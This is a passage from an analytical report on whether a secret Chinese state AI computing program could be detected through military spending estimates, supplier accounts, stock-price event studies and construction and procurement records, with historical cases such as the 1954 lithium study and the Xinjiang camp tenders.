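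Official investment statistics are too coarse to reveal either program. China reported just under 50 trillion yuan (about $7 trillion) of fixed-asset investment in 2025, a category that covers buildings, roads, machinery and other long-lived assets. The small program's yearly cost is 0.05% of this total, and the large one's is 0.5%. Official figures can also be wrong by more than the small program's entire cost. In 2018 the government of Inner Mongolia, where Ulanqab and Horinger are, admitted that it had overstated its 2016 fiscal revenue by 53 billion yuan (about $8 billion).

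### What estimates of military spending show

China's military spending is a good test of whether outsiders can reconstruct hidden state spending, because several institutions have been trying to do so for decades. *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the official defense budget for 2026 as 1.91 trillion yuan ($277 billion). That figure leaves out some military research, parts of the space program and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under military command.

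The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates China's military spending by starting from the official budget and adding the missing items, mostly from other government documents. Tian and Su (2021) reviewed this method in *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure*. They dropped arms imports and the earnings of military-owned businesses, added the coast guard's military activities, and revised the figures for the armed police, retired soldiers and construction. Their estimate for 2019 was $240 billion, which is $21 billion below SIPRI's earlier estimate, a difference three times the full cost of the small program. They still consider the estimate for military research and development highly uncertain, and that category could easily include a secret AI program.

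*Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) cites careful studies that put actual spending 27 to 33% above the official budget, which would mean $295 to $309 billion in 2024. The paper's own estimate of $471 billion is higher mainly because it adjusts for what the money can buy in China. The paper warns against using one conversion rate for everything. In 2017 the market rate was about 6.8 yuan to the dollar. World Bank surveys that year found that 4.2 yuan bought as much as a dollar across the whole economy, but that it took 9.3 yuan to match a dollar spent on machinery and equipment.

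An AI data center is mostly equipment, so the general rate would exaggerate what a yuan buys. The choice of rate explains much of the gap between the highest estimates of China's military spending and the others. Newsweek's *'True Size' of China's Military Budget Could Match US Spending* reports the largest estimate, $711 billion of buying power in 2022, from the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank.

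The US Department of Defense estimated China's military spending at $304 to $377 billion for 2024, down from $330 to $450 billion for 2023 (Bertuca, 2024, *DOD estimates actual Chinese military spending between $330B and $450B*). China's official budget grew between the two years, so the lower figures probably reflect a change in the estimate rather than lower spending. For 2025, SIPRI (2026) estimates $336 billion, and CSIS cites an estimate of $341 billion from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS).

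| Estimate | Year | Official budget | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, as reported by Bertuca | 2023 | $220 billion | $330–450 billion |
| Studies cited by Fravel and colleagues, market rates | 2024 | $232 billion | $295–309 billion |
| Fravel and colleagues, adjusted for purchasing power | 2024 | $232 billion | $471 billion |
| US Department of Defense | 2024 | $231 billion | $304–377 billion |
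| SIPRI | 2025 | $247 billion | $336 billion |
| IISS | 2025 | $247 billion | $341 billion |

Estimates of China's military spending have become more precise. In 2002, CSIS notes, the Pentagon thought China might be spending more than four times its official defense budget. It now thinks China spends 32 to 63% more than that budget. But the range for 2024 is still $73 billion wide, which is twice the large program's yearly cost and about 20 times the small one's.

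The SIPRI and IISS spending estimates differ by less than 2%, which shows that the known categories of spending are measured consistently, but not that the list of categories is complete. The estimates can include only categories that analysts know about and can find some evidence for. If the state paid for a secret data center through a channel that no analyst had thought to add, both estimates would omit it and still agree.

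Analysts can calculate the classified part of Russia's national defense budget because Russia publishes the total and some of the parts. SIPRI calculates that the classified part grew from 73% of that budget in 2024 to about 79% in 2025. China generally publishes only the total, though it occasionally divides it into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. China reported to the United Nations that equipment made up 42.4% of its spending in 2024, or about $98 billion. Adding the large program's $35 billion would raise that share to 50%, which analysts would notice if China reported it. The small program would raise it by less than one percentage point.

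The large program would also strain the official budget as a whole. The 7% increase for 2026 is worth about $19 billion, little more than half of the program's annual cost. The military would have to cut other spending or get the money from outside its budget. For example, the Department of Defense says that the state invests in and subsidises companies that do military research, and that these payments don't appear in the official defense budget.

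### How large the two programs would look

| Yearly spending | Amount | Small program ($3.5 billion) | Large program ($35 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2 trillion yuan plan | $59 billion | 6% | 59% |
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu capex, at the rate of mid-2026 | $80 billion | 4% | 44% |
| Military spending outside the official budget, 2025 (SIPRI) | $89 billion | 4% | 39% |
| Planned grid investment | $150 billion | 2% | 23% |
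| Official defense budget, 2026 | $277 billion | 1% | 13% |
| All fixed-asset investment, 2025 | about $7 trillion | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The small program could fit into almost any of these totals. The large one would distort any single company's accounts or military budget line, but a government that wanted to hide it would have no reason to put all the spending in one place. If it split the cost equally among the carriers, the grid companies, the military and a few provinces, each would pay less than $10 billion a year.

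### What the sellers' accounts show

A buyer can avoid publishing accounts more easily than its suppliers can, since many of China's equipment makers are listed on a stock exchange. The method is a subtraction:

unexplained sales = reported sales − sales to known customers − normal sales to small customers

Other items in a supplier's accounts can give earlier signs. Advance payments from customers rise when a large order arrives, often months before delivery. Inventories rise while the supplier builds the equipment and fall when it ships. A sudden rise in the share of sales going to the largest customers can show that one buyer has become important. Chinese listed companies generally disclose the share that went to their five largest customers, but they can leave out the names, and secrecy rules allow some to withhold more.

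The listed chip designer Cambricon had revenue of about 1.17 billion yuan ($160 million) in 2024. Five customers accounted for about 95% of this, and one for 79%, but the annual report did not name them. Subtracting sales to named customers would therefore leave almost all of Cambricon's revenue unexplained. An outsider can guess that the largest buyer is a big internet company or a state computing center, but the accounts would look the same if it were a front company for the military.

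Cambricon's accounts still set an upper limit on how much it could have supplied to a hidden build-up. It sold about 29,000 H100e in 2025, so it could have supplied at most 29% of the small program, even if every chip had gone to one secret buyer. A similar limit for Huawei would matter far more, but Huawei is not listed and doesn't publish how many AI chips it sells.

Rapid growth in server sales would make the small program's orders hard to spot in manufacturers' accounts. Inspur, a server manufacturer listed in Shenzhen, increased its revenue from about 66 billion yuan in 2023 to 115 billion in 2024. The small program would spend about $2.4 billion (17 billion yuan) a year on servers and networks. If Inspur had filled the entire order in 2024, the order would have accounted for about a third of that year's increase. To recognise it as unusual, an analyst would have needed to know what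 ByteDance bought, which ByteDance doesn't disclose. The large program would spend about 170 billion yuan a year, more than Inspur's total revenue. Several manufacturers would have to share that order, and their combined sales would probably exceed what analysts expected from the known buyers.

The spending should show more clearly in the accounts of smaller, more specialised suppliers. Suppose cooling equipment makes up a tenth of the small program's costs other than servers and networks, or about $110 million a year. This would be 22% of sales for a manufacturer with $500 million in revenue, and the advance payments it receives might jump before anyone had seen a building. But a careful buyer could divide the order among five manufacturers of that size. Each order would then be about 4% of sales, and ordinary errors in sales forecasts would be enough to hide it.

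The spending could also show in the orders that data center landlords report. Everlyn and colleagues found that two landlords, GDS and VNET, signed orders for 1.3 GW in the first half of 2026. The small program would be about 15% of that, a large contract but not an extraordinary one. The large program would exceed the two companies' combined total. But other landlords hold most of the market, and their contracts are harder to see.

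Sellers can also be wrong about who their customers are. The US Department of Defense reports that Huawei obtained its Ascend dies from TSMC through shell companies. TSMC is a listed company with audited accounts, and the sales were real. An analyst who subtracted sales to known customers from its revenue would have treated the revenue from the dies as accounted for, because the recorded buyer was not Huawei. The research firm TechInsights exposed the purchases in 2024 when it took apart a Huawei processor and found a TSMC die inside.

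## What stock prices could reveal

Company accounts come out months after the sales they record, but share prices change every trading day. If a supplier won a large secret order, its managers and engineers would know first, then the firms that sell it parts, and then perhaps an analyst who noticed extra shifts at its factory. Any of them could buy the supplier's shares, which would push up the price. An outsider who saw the rise could infer that somebody expected higher profits, even without knowing who had traded.

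### How an event study works

An event study measures how much of a share's movement is specific to the company. It compares the share's actual return (its percentage change in price) with the return that the movement of the whole market would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − α − β × market return

Here α is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move, and β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. The analyst estimates both from an earlier period, before the event could have affected the price. If a share with an α of 0 and a β of 1.5 rises 5% on a day when the market rises 2%, its abnormal return is 2%.

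News can take several days to reach a price, so analysts usually add up the daily abnormal returns. They then compare the total with the share's ordinary noise over the same number of days:

t = cumulative abnormal return ÷ (s × √number of days)

Here s is the standard deviation of the share's daily abnormal returns in the earlier period, a measure of their typical size. If the returns follow a bell curve and the days are independent, t falls outside the range from −2 to 2 about 5% of the time by chance. A share with an s of 3% would have to move by 6% in one day, or 12% over four days, to pass this test. Real shares have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so the rate of false alarms is somewhat higher than 5%.

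### The hydrogen bomb and the price of lithium

In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, wanted to know which metal went into the new hydrogen bomb. RAND did research for the US military, but its physicists would not tell him. He looked up the candidate metals in a government yearbook, found the companies that produced them and followed their share prices. The shares of Lithium Corporation of America stood out. Alchian circulated a memo about it, but RAND made him withdraw it within days, and no copy survives.

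In *The stock market speaks*, Newhard (2014) reconstructed the study from old newspapers, using one producer each of lithium, beryllium, thallium and thorium. Lithium Corporation's shares rose from $5.125 at the end of 1953 to $8.875 just before 1 March 1954, when the United States first tested a bomb with solid lithium fuel. Three weeks after the test, they had risen another 48%. They ended 1954 at $28.75, up 461% for the year, while the other three companies gained 61 to 64% and the Dow Jones index gained 43%.

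Alchian did not know the date of the test, but he knew the program existed, and he had only a handful of companies to choose from. Lithium Corporation was also tiny. Its reported earnings per share imply about half a million shares, so the company was worth less than $3 million at the end of 1953. Its sales doubled in 1955 and nearly doubled again in 1956. Newhard left out DuPont, Westinghouse and Monsanto because they were too large and diversified for one metal to move their shares.

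Lithium's role was only partly secret. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 January 1954 that the metal was the key to a new hydrogen bomb, and named three companies that produced it. Commercial demand was also growing. In November 1953, Lithium Corporation had reported nine-month earnings of 26 cents a share, up from 3 cents a year earlier.

Alchian recalled that Lithium Corporation's shares had climbed to about $13 by December, before the test, but they did not reach that price until 23 March, after it. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, therefore ran an event study on the last five months of 1953. The stock's cumulative abnormal return, measured against the average return from January to July, was significant from mid-November to mid-December. With weekly data and an adjustment for the market, it was significant in only one week, though daily data gave a stronger result. When Struby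 added data from later in 1954 to the baseline, the returns were mostly insignificant until the end of March. An analyst in January 1954 would have had a good hint that the metal was lithium, but not proof.

### Secret coups and the Challenger disaster

Newhard suggests that careful analysis of foreign stock exchanges could expose other secret government activities. Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011) provide the best statistical support for this idea in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*. They studied companies that had property seized by a foreign government and stood to recover it if the United States or its allies overthrew that government. They took 22 dates in five countries from declassified files. Most were days when officials had secretly approved, funded or cancelled a coup.

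A company that had lost all its assets would have earned an estimated abnormal return of 9.4% in the four days after a secret approval of a coup, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. The gain grew to 13.4% after 16 days, so the information seems to have spread slowly. Prices also responded to decisions about coups that never took place, which makes it less likely that traders were reacting to visible preparations for an attack.

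The companies in the sample had lost only 18% of their value on average, so the typical gain was 1.6%. Dube and colleagues found no effect for Cuba and suggest that investors already expected an American attempt there, or expected it to fail. They could not identify who had traded, but they document close ties between the companies and the CIA, whose director had once sat on the board of United Fruit. The researchers also knew in advance which dates and companies to examine. An outsider in the 1950s would have had to spot a 1.6% rise in one share among many, with no reason to look at that share that week.

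Everyone knew when the space shuttle Challenger exploded, at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, and the press named its four main contractors the same day. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, found that shares in three of them fell by 2 to 3%. Shares in the fourth, Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, fell by 11.86%, about 6.5 times their usual daily variation. A presidential commission took more than four months to confirm that seals in the boosters had caused the disaster. Morton Thiokol lost $200 million in market value, close to what the disaster eventually cost it.

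Some engineers had known about the weak seals, but Maloney and Mulherin found no recorded insider sales that day and no sign that anyone had made large profits. This suggests outsiders can sometimes interpret a price correctly without tracing the information behind it. But investors had only four companies to choose between and knew when the accident had happened.

An outsider looking for a hidden Chinese program would not know which companies were involved or which dates to check. If an analyst followed 100 possible suppliers for a year of about 240 trading days, about 550 of the 24,000 daily returns would be more than two standard deviations above normal by chance alone.

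### How far a secret order would move a share price

Suppose a listed supplier with a market value of $50 billion won 10% of the small reference program. The order would bring in $0.7 billion of revenue and, at a 10% margin, $70 million of profit. Investors who learned of the order should add at most $70 million to their valuation of the company, a rise of 0.14%. If the stock's daily noise is 3%, the rise is about a twentieth of that. Winning 10% of the large program would earn the supplier $700 million and raise its value by 1.4%, which is less than half of one day's noise.

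A single order could have a larger effect if investors expected more to follow. The value of a stream of future profits is approximately:

added value = yearly profit ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The supplier would earn a profit of $35 million a year from the small program, or $350 million a year from the large one, during the two years of construction. The table uses a discount rate of 10%, which is the yearly return investors demand for waiting and taking risk.

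| Rise in the value of a $50 billion supplier | Small program | Large program |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| Orders continue at the same rate indefinitely | 0.7% | 7% |
| Orders continue and grow by 5% a year | 1.4% | 14% |

A 14% rise in one day would be easy to see. But if the news leaked out evenly over three months, or about 60 trading days, the rise would not stand out, because the noise over that period would be 3% × √60, or about 23%.

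Smaller companies' stock prices would reveal more, as Lithium Corporation's did. Suppose a cooling manufacturer worth $1 billion supplied all the cooling equipment for the small program for about $220 million. At a 10% margin, the order would add 2.2% to the company's value, and steady repeat orders would add 11%. The buyer could avoid such a large effect on one company by splitting the order among several manufacturers.

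An analyst could reduce the noise by averaging the stock price moves of many suppliers. If ten suppliers each won a tenth of the large program and their noise was independent, the noise in the average would fall from 3% to about 0.95%. The 1.4% effect of a single order would then be about 1.5 standard deviations, which is suggestive but not significant. The effect for the small program would be only 0.15 standard deviations. In practice, the suppliers' stock prices tend to rise and fall together, so averaging would help less.

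These calculations also assume that the secret order adds to the supplier's sales. A chip designer that already sells everything it can make would earn no more by selling to a ministry instead of ByteDance, unless the ministry paid a higher price. Chinese AI chips are scarce, so much of a secret order might replace commercial orders without raising profits.

### Disclosure rules and state buying in China

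Chinese listed companies can legally keep a secret order out of their announcements. China's securities regulator, 中国证监会, set unified rules for delaying or omitting disclosures in *上市公司信息披露暂缓与豁免管理规定* (2025), which took effect on 1 July 2025. A company with sufficient evidence that information is a state secret doesn't have to disclose it. In its regular reports, it can use code names, combine figures or leave out key details, including customers' names. If announcing an event such as a major contract would still risk a leak, the company can skip the announcement.

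The rules don't allow the company to falsify its accounts, so profit from a secret order should eventually appear in its total earnings. Investors would probably attribute it to the AI boom. After each regular report, companies must also send the regulator and the stock exchange a record of what they withheld, which investors don't see.

A company that withholds a commercial secret must promptly disclose the facts if a rumor about the secret reaches the market. The rules contain no such duty for state secrets, which companies may not reveal in interviews, press releases or answers to investors. A company that neither confirmed nor denied a persistent rumor about a large order would therefore deserve a closer look, though companies have many ordinary reasons to ignore rumors.

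*《上市公司信息披露暂缓与豁免管理规定》立法说明*, an explanatory note from China's securities regulator (中国证监会), reports that a few companies had promoted their business by hinting at secret work, and that others were suspected of abusing the exemptions to avoid disclosure. The 2025 rules ban such promotion. If it continued, a company's share price could rise on hints of a military contract that was small or didn't exist.

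The rules also penalize anyone who uses an exemption to trade on inside information. American insiders faced much less legal risk at the time of the 1954 lithium test, because the court ruling that barred them from trading on secret information came 12 years later. A Chinese engineer who bought shares because of a secret military order would risk prosecution for the trade, and the investigation could lead to more serious charges of leaking state secrets. These risks should make informed buying rarer and prices less revealing.

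The government also tries to influence share prices directly. 彭 (2025), in *政策有望多维发力 持续稳定和活跃资本市场*, quotes experts who expected the government to build up a strategic reserve of forces for steadying the stock market. Three months later the regulator promised to consolidate the market's stability and bring in more long-term money, according to Global Times' *CSRC pledges to make efforts to consolidate stabilization, positive market trends* (2025). If state funds buy the whole market, an event study removes most of the effect through β. But if they buy mainly large technology companies, those shares will have positive abnormal returns unrelated to new orders.

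### The rally of November 2026

On the morning of 12 November 2026, shares in Cambricon rose by more than 10% to 991 yuan, valuing the company at 623 billion yuan, or about $93 billion (易, 2026, *直线拉升！寒武纪涨超10%*). That gain of roughly $8.5 billion within hours is more than the small program's entire cost, and about 120 times the $70 million in profit from a tenth of that program.

Cambricon's share price kept rising that morning, to a gain of about 12%. The STAR 50, an index of large companies on Shanghai's technology exchange, was up 4%, according to 证券时报's *暴涨超12%，寒武纪股价重上1000元* (2026). With a β of 1.5 and an α of 0, Cambricon's abnormal return would have been 6%, just enough to count as significant if its daily noise was 3%. An analyst looking for a secret order might have accepted this as evidence of one and stopped investigating.

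Cambricon's competitors had risen just as much. 金融界's *大幅拉升！国产芯片齐爆发，国产GPU四小龙集体走强* (2026) lists gains of 9.7% for Moore Threads, 10.7% for MetaX, 11% for Biren and 16.8% for Enflame, an average of 12%. Compared with these four, Cambricon had no abnormal return. This comparison is better at removing false alarms, but it would also remove a real signal if the state had ordered chips from all five companies.

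The rally had at least three innocent explanations, one of which was strong earnings. Moore Threads had more than quadrupled its revenue in the first nine months of the year and made a profit, and Cambricon's profit for the same period was up 131%. But Cambricon's results were already public. It had announced a record quarter on 26 October, when its shares rose only 3.84%, to 968 yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026).

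A rebound is another explanation. Two days after those results, Ge (2026) reported in *Chart of the Day* that shares in Cambricon and another chip designer, Hygon, had slid despite surging earnings, because investors were selling technology shares and doubted the returns on AI investment. By 11 November Cambricon's price had fallen to about 900 yuan from a June record of at least 1,460. Its sales had grown while its shares fell, so even a large secret order might have coincided with a falling price.

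Speculation probably also played a part. 中金在线's *寒王重返千元、四小龙集体暴涨 算力芯片赛道爆了！发生了什么？* (2026) reports that the shares of several smaller companies rose along with the chipmakers', including Kede Education and Ruichen Environmental, neither of which is mainly a chip company. Individual investors do much of the trading in Chinese shares, and they often buy any stock connected with a popular theme.

Another rally followed within three weeks. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) attributes it to tighter American export restrictions, which investors expected to push Chinese AI developers toward domestic chips. The gains spread to makers of chip equipment and memory, and to companies that supply Huawei's Ascend chips. A secret state order for Ascend chips would probably raise the same shares, so the pattern of gains could not show whether such an order or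 the restrictions had caused the rally.

### When a quiet market counts as evidence

It is tempting to argue that a secret build-up can't exist because it would have moved the market. How much a quiet market proves depends on how far prices should have moved. Suppose news of an order reaches the price of a $50 billion supplier on a single day, which the analyst somehow knows, and the share's noise is 3%. The analyst calls the day quiet if the abnormal return is below 6%. On a bell curve, the chances are:

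| What the news adds to the supplier's value | Chance of a quiet day |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because there is no program | 97.7% |
| 0.14% (small program, one order) | 97.5% |
| 1.4% (large program, one order) | 94% |
| 7% (large program, steady repeat orders) | 37% |
| 14% (large program, growing orders) | 0.4% |

A day without an unusual stock price move is almost as likely with the small program as without it, so it is almost no evidence either way. It would be strong evidence against a large program that investors expected to grow, but only if the news arrived suddenly and the analyst was watching the right company on the right day.

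The orders would also have to go to publicly traded companies. Huawei, the most likely source of the chips, is privately held, so an analyst could watch only the share prices of its listed suppliers. Somebody who knew about the orders would have to trade on that knowledge despite the penalties, and the orders would have to add to the suppliers' profits instead of replacing other sales.

Finally, the news would have to surprise investors. They already knew about the 2 trillion yuan state plan for data centers, and share prices probably reflected some of the expected orders before any company won one. If a secret program bought its equipment under that plan, investors might have priced in the profits correctly but been wrong about who would use the computers.

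## What construction records reveal

Construction records can show where equipment will go, while a jump in a supplier's share price can at most suggest that somebody has placed a large order. Before building a data center, a Chinese developer has to submit documents to several local offices, most of which publish part of what they receive. Anyone who reads Chinese can search these filings, but they are scattered across hundreds of local websites.

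### The papers a data center leaves

The main records appear in roughly this order:

| Record | Who publishes it | What it usually contains |
|---|---|---|
| Investment registration | Local development and reform commission | Company, location, size, planned investment |
| Land sale | Local natural resources bureau | Plot and its area, buyer, price, permitted use |
| Energy review | Provincial or local planning agency | Expected yearly electricity use, sometimes the number of racks |
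| Environmental assessment | Local environment bureau | Site plan, substation, diesel generators, cooling |
| Construction and equipment tenders | Government procurement and public bidding websites | Specifications, winning supplier, price |
| Company registration | State Administration for Market Regulation | Shareholders, legal representative, registered capital |
| Local press | Newspapers and county governments | Total cost, computing capacity, opening date |
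| Job advertisements | The company, on recruitment sites | Location, skills, sometimes the type of chip |

The investment registration is only a notification, so the developer doesn't have to prove that it has the money, the power supply or the chips. But the registration gives the project a national code that later permits also carry. A researcher who has found one document can search for the others by that code or by the company's name.

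The energy review is the best guide to a site's size. An outsider can convert the expected electricity use into IT power:

IT power ≈ yearly electricity use ÷ (8,760 hours × overhead × load)

China normally requires a review for any project that uses at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, which includes even a 1 MW data center. A filing for 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year would imply 150 to 250 MW of IT capacity, about the size of the small reference program. This estimate assumes that the data center uses 1.2 to 1.5 times as much electricity as its IT equipment alone, because of cooling and other losses, and runs at 60% to 80% of capacity, which are the usual ranges.

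Tenders come closest to describing the equipment, but they mainly cover state buyers. State-funded projects must put any large contract out to bid, while a private company such as ByteDance can order servers without publishing anything.

Local newspapers fill some of the gaps, because county officials like to advertise new investment. Chen, for example, cites Zhejiang media reports for the capacity of the Jiashan data center. Sinocities built its map of inland data centers from news reports and company announcements. The investment announced for these projects came to almost 75% of the 400 billion yuan that planners expected the computing hubs to attract, but some projects had not yet broken ground.

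Job advertisements can reveal which chips a company uses, but not how many it has. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) quotes an advertisement in which the AI company Z.ai boasted of training an image model entirely on domestic chips.

### Bloomberg's 39 data centers

The best test of these records so far is Bloomberg's July 2025 investigation, *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*. Its reporters went through investment approvals, tender documents and company filings for data centers in China's western deserts. They found plans to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which companies can't sell to China without a US license.

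Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that the plans covered 39 sites in Xinjiang and Qinghai, with about 70% of the capacity meant for a single state-owned data center in Yiwu, a county in eastern Xinjiang. That share is around 80,500 chips. A company called Nyocor planned one of the larger projects elsewhere, with 625 servers and about 5,000 chips, but only 250 of the servers were in the first phase.

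H100 and H200 chips have the same peak speed, so the plans amounted to about 115,000 H100e, slightly more than the small reference program. So outsiders have already discovered plans of that size from public documents alone. None of the people Bloomberg spoke to who were familiar with US smuggling investigations said they had previously known about the Xinjiang projects. But the developers were not trying to hide and named the banned chips in their own filings, which a secret program would be unlikely to do.

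The documents did not explain how the companies would get the chips. Bloomberg's sources doubted that any smuggling network could deliver more than 100,000 of them to one place, and two senior Biden administration officials estimated that all of China had about 25,000 such chips. That figure now looks far too low, since even the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is more than ten times as high. China probably had enough chips for Yiwu, but that doesn't show that any went there.

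Reporters who visited Yiwu found construction under way, including a large solar power tower. Eight data center operators there ignored or rejected interview requests, or agreed and then canceled at short notice. Bloomberg said it had no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips, or that smaller numbers had gone to centralized sites.

Nobody appears to have shown publicly since then whether the chips arrived in Yiwu. A Reuters review of government procurement documents, published by Malay Mail (2025), found 12.4 billion yuan (about $1.7 billion) of state investment in computing centers in roughly the first half of 2025, most of it in Xinjiang, where Yiwu is located. Xinjiang officials also said they had already built a data center with 24,000 petaflops. Tom's Hardware equates this with 12,000 H100s, which is right if the officials were counting 8-bit operations. If they were counting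 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics on AI computing often do, it would be about 24,000 H100s.

A later Reuters review had the same problem. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) reports that Reuters examined more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. It found projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips with a combined value of over 23 billion yuan ($3 billion). That total combines plans, signed contracts and finished installations, and includes buildings and power systems. A site in Gansu was expected to receive thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but Reuters could not establish whether they arrived.

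### Records of chips that arrived

Documents from after a delivery are better evidence. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao offered computing hardware as collateral for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan. The loan documents, which went to Chinese regulators in November 2026, included the serial number of a GB300 NVL72 rack, one of Nvidia's most powerful products, which is illegal to ship to China without an American license. A second company had described a GB200 server at the same Shanghai data center when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

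The site has ties to Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose import records and physical inventory differ by about 50,000 chips. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced the rack to the manufacturer Gigabyte, and that Shuoyao describes its relationship with Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation. The serial number is strong evidence that the rack exists and is in Shanghai, but one rack holds only 72 chips, or about 180 H100e, and the small program would need around 550 racks. A ministry that paid for them with public money would also have no reason to pledge them to a bank.

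Government procurement notices can also show completed purchases, though often vaguely. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) examined a June 2026 notice recording that a supercomputing center under US sanctions had bought graphics cards and small AI computers. The notice names the buyer and the winning supplier and gives the price as 148,500 yuan ($22,000). However, it gives the quantity as "one batch" and lists the graphics card as "RTX5090", which could mean either the restricted version or one Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

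Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200 chips for 874,700 yuan in October 2026, according to a notice on its website. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that Reuters found this purchase among 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. The university had also signed five contracts to rent computing power. Two gave its cybersecurity school access to servers with eight H200s each for seven months.

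The rental contracts show who uses the chips, but they are worth only a few hundred thousand yuan each, and they come from a university with routine purchasing rules. ChinaTalk's estimate includes 45,000 H100e for government surveillance, military-related and industrial AI combined. ChinaTalk is less confident in this number than in any other in the estimate, because military AI use "leaves essentially no public trace".

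### The Strider and SCSP count

Bloomberg started from particular projects, whereas Strider and SCSP tried to list every AI data center in China and check who was behind each one. Their most prominent number, more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024, comes from an analyst at a research center affiliated with China's industry ministry. Strider itself identified 207, of which 106 were at least partly operating and 101 were only announced.

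The count included only facilities that were called an "intelligence computing center" or "supercomputing center" in Chinese and that authoritative Chinese sources described as serving deep learning, machine learning or other services based on advanced algorithms. Each facility also needed a Chinese owner and a public announcement before March 2025. These criteria are sensible for counting the open build-up, but they would miss an AI data center that its owner called a "digital industry park", as well as any site that nobody had announced.

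The two organisations also report that 88 of 856 entities involved in the build-up have ties to the military, the defense industry or organisations under US restrictions. Only 318 of the 856 own the data centers, operate them or supply their technology, and almost all the others are direct parent companies of those firms. A tie can be as weak as being registered as a supplier to the armed forces, and the US government lists China's big telecom carriers as military companies. Since the carriers hold about a third of the country's data center capacity, a tie is weak evidence of what any particular building is for.

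The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, a $1.5 billion project, promotes "smart military" services such as drone development and the analysis of combat images. Two state-owned companies, neither on a US restriction list, founded it with Huawei. Its marketing shows that a civilian center is seeking military customers, but not how much of its computing they use.

The computing totals are less reliable. Strider counted more than 750 exaflops, but more than half of that was at sites that had only been announced, and it included the full planned capacity of projects built in phases. It could not always tell whether figures were for 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic. The report also gives the number of data centers with known capacity as 184 in one place and 170 in another, while its breakdown adds up to 168. Strider sells intelligence about companies' links to the Chinese state, and outsiders can't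 easily check the links it found because it used proprietary data.

### The Xinjiang camps

Public construction records have already exposed one large program that the Chinese state denied. From 2017, the government of Xinjiang detained probably a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in what it called re-education facilities. In August 2018 a Chinese official told a United Nations committee in Geneva that no re-education centers existed.

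By then, the German researcher Adrian Zenz had published an analysis of 73 tenders, worth about 680 million yuan ($108 million), that local governments had posted to find builders for such facilities. The specifications included perimeter walls, barbed wire, watchtowers and surveillance systems, which an ordinary school would not need. Shawn Zhang, a law student in Canada, looked up locations from the tenders in public satellite images and found new compounds with the same features. In October 2018 Xinjiang changed its regulations to provide for "vocational training centers", and officials began to defend the camps in public.

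The tenders covered only part of the Xinjiang camp program. In 2020 BuzzFeed News found more than 260 fortified compounds by starting instead from places that the Chinese mapping service Baidu had blanked out. The records also did not stay online. The Associated Press reported in December 2019 that Xinjiang officials were deleting data and destroying documents after leaks about the camps. Much of the evidence survived because researchers had saved copies.

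The 73 tenders are the strongest reason to think that construction records could expose a secret computing program. They were worth less than 2% of the small program's cost, and the state had powerful reasons to hide what they described. Secrecy failed because many county governments had to build quickly and used their normal purchasing procedures.

A data center program would be easier to disguise than the camps. It needs far fewer sites, and its builders would order the same transformers, cooling units and server racks as commercial operators, so its tenders would include nothing as distinctive as a watchtower. Researchers also had a reason to look for the camps, because detainees' relatives abroad noticed that they had disappeared.

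### Secret projects and closed databases

Chinese law exempts secret projects from much of the usual paperwork. Projects that involve state secrets don't go through the public platform for investment registration. The 2023 rules on energy reviews excused them from submitting a separate energy report, and the bidding law doesn't require open tenders for them. The armed forces publish only unclassified tenders on their own website. The military could therefore legally build a data center for its own use on its own land without creating any of the first five records in the table.

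The exemptions do less to stop others involved from revealing a project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the public statements and documents of data center suppliers, since a data center needs many specialised components besides chips, and monitoring news reports and social media for hidden construction. A builder may list an unnamed "large computing project" among its achievements, or a cooling company may advertise for technicians in a remote county. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities leave fewer such traces because they employ fewer people and attract less attention. The small program would need two or three large buildings and a few main contractors. The large one would need ten times as much of everything, which would make it much harder to keep every subcontractor quiet.

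The state could also build through an ordinary company and file all the usual paperwork. The filings might then name a project company that is only a few months old and whose ultimate owner is two or three levels up. Strider traced ownership only one level above the companies it found, so its method could miss such an owner. Some companies are hard to trace at all. Reuters could not find contact details for the supplier that sold Northwestern Polytechnical University its two H200s.

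Foreign researchers have also lost access to many records. In 2022 and 2023, Chinese data services such as Qichacha and Wind restricted what foreign users could see about Chinese companies, and in April 2023 CNKI, the country's main academic database, suspended foreign access to some of its collections. Many local government websites don't load from outside China. A researcher may therefore fail to find a record because the project is secret, because an official has deleted the page, or because the record can't be accessed from abroad.

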